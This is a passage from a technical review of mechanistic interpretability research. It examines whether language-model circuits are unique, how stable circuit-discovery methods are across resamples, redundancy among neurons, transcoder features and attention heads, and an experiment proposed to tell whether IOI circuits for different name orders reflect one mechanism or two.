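These counts use a lenient standard. A circuit qualifies if it gives the right answers by itself, even if the full network relies mostly on other parts, and adding a useless edge to a valid circuit can produce another valid circuit. A circuit for XOR also has to get only four input combinations right. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

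If the goal is to predict or control a network, an explanation may not need to be unique. Comparing circuits across prompts is more demanding, because if each of two prompts has many valid circuits, a researcher could pick a pair that matches or a pair that doesn't, and either pair would pass the usual tests.

### Unstable methods are a separate problem

Circuits can also differ because the search method is unreliable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using edge attribution patching and its variants. They resampled each dataset with replacement and searched for a new circuit each time. The circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56. When they paraphrased the prompts instead, the average was 0.80.

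Some of the variation comes from the prompts themselves. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of each edge varied across prompts, with a standard deviation often about half of the average effect. The gradient-based approximation varied more, often with a standard deviation larger than the average.

Low overlap in this study is weak evidence for multiple valid circuits, because many of the circuits were poor. After random resampling, their predictions differed from the full model's 44% of the time on average. For IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, different settings produced circuits of only 3 to 12 edges, and each made a different prediction from the model on at least 69% of prompts. Two inaccurate circuits can easily differ even if only one accurate circuit exists. The copying study avoids this problem, at least in the larger models, because its circuits perform well there.

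Méloux and colleagues likewise say that unstable results are consistent with explanations being non-unique but don't prove it. They recommend reporting how much a circuit changes over at least 100 resamples, and tentatively suggest calling it stable only if the average similarity is at least 0.8. Better methods can remove some of the variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a scoring method, CEAP, whose circuits are more consistent than those from the usual gradient-averaging method and about as faithful.

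### Alternative sets of neurons, features and heads

The copying study leaves open whether circuits made of smaller units also have interchangeable parts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested this with individual MLP neurons. The prompts require two steps, such as identifying the main character of *The Lion King* (Simba) and then that character's main enemy (Scar). For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to their values from when the model answers only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases across three small models, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as Simba.

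Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the model's preferred answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident in the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after looking at some of the data, so the pattern needs confirmation.

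Values from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect is general disruption. These results show that different neurons can divert a computation. But neurons that can change an answer don't necessarily compute it, so the results don't identify two complete circuits for the task. Yavuz also cites Chen and colleagues, who found several structurally different and faithful circuits for the same task in large language models. Their result is closer to what the copying study found.

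For dictionary features, the evidence is less direct. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) applies ACDC-style pruning to the features of cross-layer transcoders. Removing a single feature usually had no measurable effect. The exceptions averaged about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and about 255 in Llama-3.2-1B. Gradient-based rankings gave better results for larger circuits, so at least some features with no effect by themselves seem to contribute in combination, though others may be irrelevant.

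This kind of redundancy could make feature circuits ambiguous in the same way as circuits made of heads and MLPs. One could test this directly by finding several feature circuits for one behaviour within a single dictionary, then running each on the prompts used to find the others. The circuits need to share a dictionary because retraining it with a different seed changes the features.

Larger units, such as attention heads, don't always have alternatives. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest sets of heads that carry the answer in IOI. They replaced the outputs of a set of heads with those from another prompt and checked how often the model gave the other prompt's answer. In each of five models with GPT-2 small's architecture but different training seeds, exactly one pair of heads met their threshold for this rate. GPT-2 small itself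 needed three heads.

This doesn't conflict with the copying study, because the test concerns only which heads carry the answer, not every connection needed to compute it. It suggests that asking for the smallest set of fairly large units can sometimes produce a unique result, although Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler circuits wasn't enough to do so in their small networks.

### What would settle the question for IOI

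Franco and colleagues described the families of IOI circuits they found as different mechanisms, while Bayat Makou and colleagues described the different copying circuits they found as one mechanism. Both could be right, because changing common words to rare ones leaves the copying rule the same, but changing the order of two names can require the model to mark the answer differently. The two studies also looked for different things. The copying study compared connections between components, while many of the IOI differences concern what information passes through the same head.

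However, Franco and colleagues didn't run a transfer test. Their method could also produce spurious differences, because it stops searching once it has found enough signals to account for a head's attention. If two signals do the same job, it may list only the one that ranked higher on that prompt.

A decisive experiment would use the same names and wording in both orders, and find several circuits for each order from separate sets of prompts. Researchers would match edges by the role of each token, since the answer changes position. When testing a circuit, they would keep only its selected edges. If the circuits worked equally well on both orders, the families would probably be two descriptions of one mechanism. If each order's circuits worked on new prompts in that order but failed on the other order, that would be strong evidence of two mechanisms. If only one order's circuits failed on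 the other order, the result would be ambiguous.

The circuits that Franco and colleagues traced can't be used this way as they stand, because they leave out what the MLPs read. But researchers could take the signals found on prompts with one name order and remove them from prompts with the other. If the two families are separate mechanisms, removing the BABA signals should damage BABA prompts and largely spare ABBA prompts. Because a backup signal could hide the damage, researchers would also need to remove both sets of signals together. If that hurt ABBA prompts much more than removing the ABBA signals alone, the supposedly separate BABA signals would be acting as a backup on ABBA prompts too.
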